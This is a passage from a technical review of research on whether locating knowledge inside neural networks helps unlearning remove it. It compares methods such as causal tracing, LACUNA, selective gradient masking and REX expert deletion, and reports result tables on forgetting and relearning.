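Showing that removing a feature is enough to stop a behaviour requires removing it and checking that nothing else can produce the behaviour. The choice of prompts also matters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that an edit can appear to have no effect in one set of contexts but change behaviour in others. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, steering and removal both supported the direction's role, but projecting it out at every layer still left 14 of the original 44 clarifying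 questions.

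## Does locating a capability show how to remove it?

Developers who need to delete dangerous knowledge or personal data want more than the partial reduction that Jalal-Kamali achieved. They usually use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. In localized unlearning, they look for the weights that hold the knowledge and change only those, hoping to leave everything else intact. This works only if the weights that hold the knowledge are also the right ones to change.

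### Four claims and their evidence

A report that researchers have located and removed a capability can mean four different things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These parts matter for the capability | Removing or patching them has a larger effect than doing the same to comparable parts |
| Removing them stops it | With all of them gone at once, performance falls to the level of a model that never learned it, and other abilities survive |
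| Nothing else carries it | Reworded questions and the model's internal activations reveal no more than they would in a model that never learned it |
| It does not come back with further training | After the same training, the model does no better than one that never learned it |

Suppose a model states a fact whenever the fact's score is above 2. Route A contributes 3 to the score and route B contributes 1. Deleting A lowers the score from 4 to 1, so the model stops stating the fact, and the first two claims are true. The third is false because B still contributes 1. If training on unrelated text then raises B's contribution to 2.5, the model states the fact again, and the fourth claim is false too.

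In the last three rows, the reference is a model that never learned the capability. Any capable model can learn a fact by training on text that contains it, so the return of a fact after such training proves little. Its return is informative if the training text did not contain the fact, or if the model relearns the fact faster than the reference model learns it.

Gradient estimates, pruning scores and steering results bear mainly on the first claim, and with the errors already described.

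### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Researchers used causal tracing, the corrupt-and-restore method, to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL. It pointed to certain MLP layers, and developers of editing methods treated those layers as the place to change a fact. In 2023, Hase and others tested whether tracing predicts which MLP layer is best to edit when overriding a stored fact with a new one. They found that it does not, and that they could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones tracing had identified.

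An edit can override a fact without deleting it. Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" whenever the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. An editor changes a later layer so that it adds 5 to the logit of "Rome" on the same prompts. The model now answers "Rome", although the later layer never held the fact and the early layer still adds 3 to the logit of "Paris".

The same example shows why a successful edit is weak evidence of where a capability is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* proposes judging a location by the best possible intervention there, rather than by whether one particular edit has the expected effect. Tracing can also mislead. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Identity Lives* that a layer may have a strong effect only because it passes on information that other layers store.

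Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* to test the assumption that finding and modifying specific parameters removes unwanted knowledge effectively. They concluded that the assumption does not hold. A method can remove knowledge well by changing a small, carefully chosen set of weights, but the choice of weights may not be the reason it works.

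In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) wrote synthetic facts into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, either into its own weights or into a LoRA, so they knew where each fact was stored. Their localization score identified the right place in 17 of 18 pairs. They then tried to unlearn 36 facts by changing one place or the other. Changing the LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36, and the better place to intervene matched the place of storage for only 17.

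The experiment shows only that one kind of update suited this unlearning method better, wherever the fact was. If half of the facts were in each place and one place was nearly always better to change, the better place had to match the fact's location about half the time. The result therefore does not show that location would be useless in choosing between two places that were equally easy to change.

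A second test by Qian and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They compared ten ways of choosing which MLP weights to update in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, updating the same number of weights each time. The score was the amount forgotten minus the damage to other knowledge. Under both unlearning objectives, choosing weights at random outscored seven of the other nine methods, including two from Lee and colleagues. But nobody knows where these models stored the facts, so those methods might have scored below random choice because they picked the wrong weights.

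### Writing personal data into known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty by choosing in advance where a model would store its data. They argue that defining the true location with an attribution method would be circular, since it would only measure whether two methods agree.

They started from two open models of the OLMo family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued their training on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal profiles:

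1. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the model's weights, leaving out the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks.
2. When a training text came from a profile, they set the gradient to zero everywhere except in that group's weights.
3. When a text was ordinary, they let it change every weight.
4. They kept the profiles that the model could recite afterwards, and marked three groups for forgetting and three for keeping.

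The smallest share of the weights that worked was 5%. With 1% or 2%, neither model memorized the profiles well enough to be useful. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

Each unlearning method had to erase 100 profiles and preserve 100 others for each of four fields (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence). Boglioni and colleagues measured the method's precision, which is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Precision is 0.5 for indiscriminate changes and 1 for perfect targeting. They measured the change in several ways and used each method's best result.

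The experiment tested three current methods and a fourth, OracleGrad, that is given the true location of the data to forget. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely. AlphaEdit rewrites MLP matrices in layers that earlier causal tracing had picked out. MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules where the data to forget differs from the data to keep. OracleGrad can change only the weights that hold the data to forget, and it raises the loss on that data while lowering it on the rest.

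The table shows the results for email addresses. "Forget" and "keep" give the share of each answer that the model still reproduced.

| Method | Forget, 1B | Keep, 1B | Precision, 1B | Forget, 7B | Keep, 7B | Precision, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 | 9.8% | 100% | 0.512 |
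| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | 0.911 |

None of the current methods targeted the right weights. Across all fields and both models, their precision stayed between 0.500 and 0.516. OracleGrad removed almost all of the targeted knowledge and kept the rest. It also did little damage elsewhere, lowering general knowledge on the 7B model by 1.5 percentage points, while SimNPO lowered it by 28.8.

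A method can suppress an answer without changing the right weights. MemFlex matched OracleGrad on email addresses in the 7B model with a precision of 0.500. On phone numbers in the 1B model, MemFlex left 1.5% of the answers and SimNPO left 1.7%, compared with 6.3% for OracleGrad.

The methods also differed in tests of whether the erased data could resurface. For email addresses, models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex again leaked a large part of the forget set, while SimNPO leaked less and OracleGrad least. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise changes erase data and imprecise ones hide it. Their results for other fields fit this interpretation less well. For phone numbers and licences, SimNPO resisted leakage as well as OracleGrad did, and in one setting MemFlex leaked nothing.

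Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the precision scores. The forget weights are scattered at random through every matrix, and a classifier trained to recognise them from the model's own weights did hardly better than guessing. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole layers or modules, so they could not have matched this pattern even if they had known exactly which layers matter. Boglioni and colleagues had also tried placing the data in whole heads and neurons, and the models memorized it about equally well. A benchmark built that way would have been a fairer test of AlphaEdit and MemFlex.

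OracleGrad also differs from the others in its training objective, and Boglioni and colleagues do not test the same objective on all weights or on a random set of the same size. Their results therefore show that unlearning in the right place can work very well, but not how much of the success is due to the location.

When Qian and colleagues used that objective on the 7B model without the true location, the best way to choose weights varied by field. A method based on causal analysis clearly beat theirs when they included birth cities and roughly tied when they did not. With new random seeds, the causal method was slightly ahead again.

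### Evidence that location helps

Ko and colleagues found a case where the choice of layers made a large difference. They took models that answer questions about images, trained them on invented people, and then tried to make them forget some of those people without using data about the rest.

Before unlearning, the researchers used causal tracing to look for the stored identities and found strong effects in both MLP and attention layers. To separate storage from transmission, they also copied weights from the model that had learned the people into the version from before that training. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, copying only the MLP weights restored about 80% of what copying both kinds restored, and copying only the attention weights restored 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the MLP and attention weights partly duplicate each other.

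They then applied the same unlearning objective to different layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The MLP sets in the table all have the same number of layers, and the scores are the share of answers that gave the true fact.

| Layers changed | People to forget | People to keep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| All layers | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| MLP, strongest tracing effect | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLP, middling effect | 66.0% | 72.3% |
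| MLP, weakest effect | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| MLP, random | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention, around its tracing peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |

Only changes to the located MLP layers produced both substantial forgetting and good retention. Changing random layers destroyed the model's knowledge of everyone. Changing the attention layers caused very little forgetting, despite their strong peak in the tracing results. Tracing alone would therefore have left two candidate locations, one of them wrong, and the weight-copying test was needed to choose between them. In that respect, the results are consistent with those of Hase and others.

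The comparison with random layers may exaggerate the benefit of locating the capability. Ko and colleagues excluded the first two layers from the located set, and changing them as part of a random set could do unusual damage. A random set might also have done better with gentler training, since the model had plainly changed too much. Each result comes from a single training run.

Ko and colleagues' full method, PAVA, adds training that preserves the model's answers about clothing, hair and background in the same pictures. PAVA reduced the share of true answers about the people to be forgotten to 36%. When Ko and colleagues retrained the model on some of those people, its accuracy on the others rose by only 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 when the same objective was applied to all layers. This is good evidence that PAVA resists retraining, but the second claim is still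 false because, before any retraining, more than a third of the model's answers about the people to be forgotten were still true.

Other studies also support localization. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found parameter vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but directly ablating them removed the associated knowledge and made the models less susceptible to attacks. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani (2025) reports that a better way of selecting critical parameters improved the balance between forgetting and accuracy.

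### Random weights can do as well as selected ones

A study of individual weights in image classifiers came to the opposite conclusion. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) examined SalUn, a method that updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the data to forget. The researchers made a small network forget one of ten kinds of object by updating either the half of the weights with the largest gradients, a random half, or all of them. The objective and the amount of training were the same in each case.

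All three reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%. Habbati and colleagues then tested whether the network still represented the class. They averaged its internal activations on five pictures of the class and checked whether the activations for other pictures of the class were closest to that average.

| Network | Forgotten class recognised from activations |
|---|---|
| Weights with the largest gradients updated | 93.2% |
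| Random weights updated | 93.9% |
| All weights updated | 93.6% |
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 41.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% |

Judging by its output, the network had lost the class completely, but its activations still separated the class almost perfectly, so the third claim was false regardless of which weights the update changed. The retrained network is an essential baseline because it scored 41.5% without having seen the class. Features learned from other objects help to recognise it. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the retrained network and the SalUn network both scored 25.5%, so this test did not distinguish them.

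Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to the gradient. About 92% of its squared size was already in the later layers before they applied any mask, so every mask left most of the change there. The masks were also hardly specific to a class. Masks for two different classes had a Jaccard overlap of 0.397, and a mask for one class overlapped by 0.395 with a mask computed from the data to keep. By comparison, two random halves of the weights have an overlap of one third, because a quarter of all weights are in both and three-quarters are in at least one.

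They then froze the last block and the output layer and changed only earlier weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, and the class remained easy to recover. Training could suppress the answer by changing weights almost anywhere in the network.

These results need not contradict those of Ko and colleagues. A random half of the weights includes about half of every important layer, so updating it can achieve most of what updating all the weights does, but a random set of whole layers can miss the important ones. Choosing the right layers may therefore matter even when choosing the right weights within them does not. The two studies also differ in model, task and objective, and Habbati and colleagues limit their conclusion to small image classifiers.

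### Training a part that developers can remove

If finding knowledge after training is so unreliable, developers can instead control where the model puts it. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and others introduced in 2025, does this from the start of training. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used it to train language models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to isolate. In every layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They treated the training texts in three ways:

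- Biology articles changed only the reserved parts.
- A random 10% of other articles ran with the reserved parts set to zero, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles changed everything as usual.

The second rule also makes zero a suitable replacement value for the reserved parts, because the rest of the network has trained with them at zero.

Wybitul and colleagues tested whether unlearning is easier in a model that keeps its subjects apart. They used the masking for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The more they used it, the further apart the model's activations on biology and on other subjects became. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods, which did not use the locations of the reserved parts, rather than deleting those parts. For the same increase in loss on biology, the ordinary model lost about four times as much on other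 subjects as the best-separated models did with two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much with the third. The masking may have changed the models in other ways too, but the result suggests that the damage from unlearning depends on how the model learned as well as on which weights the method changes.

Most developers already have a trained model and cannot retrain it from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move existing knowledge into removable parts. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The three models they used have 128 or 256 experts per layer and use eight for each token.

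REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, and general text cannot use the new experts. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and other text elsewhere. Jin and colleagues then delete the new experts and apply RMU as a cleanup step. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction.

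The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
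| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Cleanup only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Deletion and cleanup, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Deletion alone left most of the knowledge in place. In Qwen3.5, the score fell by 20.3 of the 58.2 percentage points between the original model's score and guessing. In Gemma 4, it fell by 8.7 of 53.9. The new experts clearly mattered, though, because deleting an equal number of randomly chosen original experts in Intern-S2 left the score almost unchanged at about 79%.

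Jin and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, the 48.4-point gain (from 32.4% to 80.8%) from putting the new experts back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 model. This shows that the new experts are enough to supply the knowledge, but not that they were the only place it was stored. The figures for Intern-S2 show both routes.

| Remaining weights | New experts present | New experts deleted |
|---|---|---|
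| Before cleanup | 79.4% | 64.3% |
| After cleanup | 61.9% | 29.6% |

Deleting the experts alone lowers the score by 15.1 points, and cleaning only the other weights lowers it by 17.5. Doing both lowers it by 49.8 points, which is more than the sum of the separate losses (32.6), as in an OR combination.

The same study shows why masking has to start early. When Jin and colleagues applied only the gradient rule from selective gradient masking to the already trained Intern-S2, deleting the new experts left a score of 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for the whole procedure. The rule controls where new knowledge is stored, but it doesn't remove knowledge already stored in the other experts.

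Removal moderately reduced general knowledge. Qwen3.5's score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the losses, although they make up only 15% of the questions.

Fine-tuning then restored about half to two-thirds of the lost biology score. Because the fine-tuning text contained no life-science material, the model probably recovered these answers from knowledge it still had, so both the third and the fourth claims fail. But the deletion was still of some use. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores after fine-tuning (63.0% and 64.6%) almost match those after deletion without cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%), so fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the effect of the deletion. In the models that had only the cleanup, nearly all the knowledge returned. Fine-tuning restored less of the hazardous cybersecurity knowledge,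 between a quarter and a third of what had been lost.

REX's best results after training came when Jin and colleagues reattached the new experts to the cleaned-up model, fine-tuned them together, and then deleted the experts. The biology scores were 42.8%, 55.0% and 41.3%, lower than in the models that lost their experts before fine-tuning. The router had sent related text to the new experts, so deleting them removed much of what the model had regained. This protects against relearning when a developer trains the model before release. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the new experts to reattach, so the scores of 55.7% to 64.6% are a better guide to what further training could restore.
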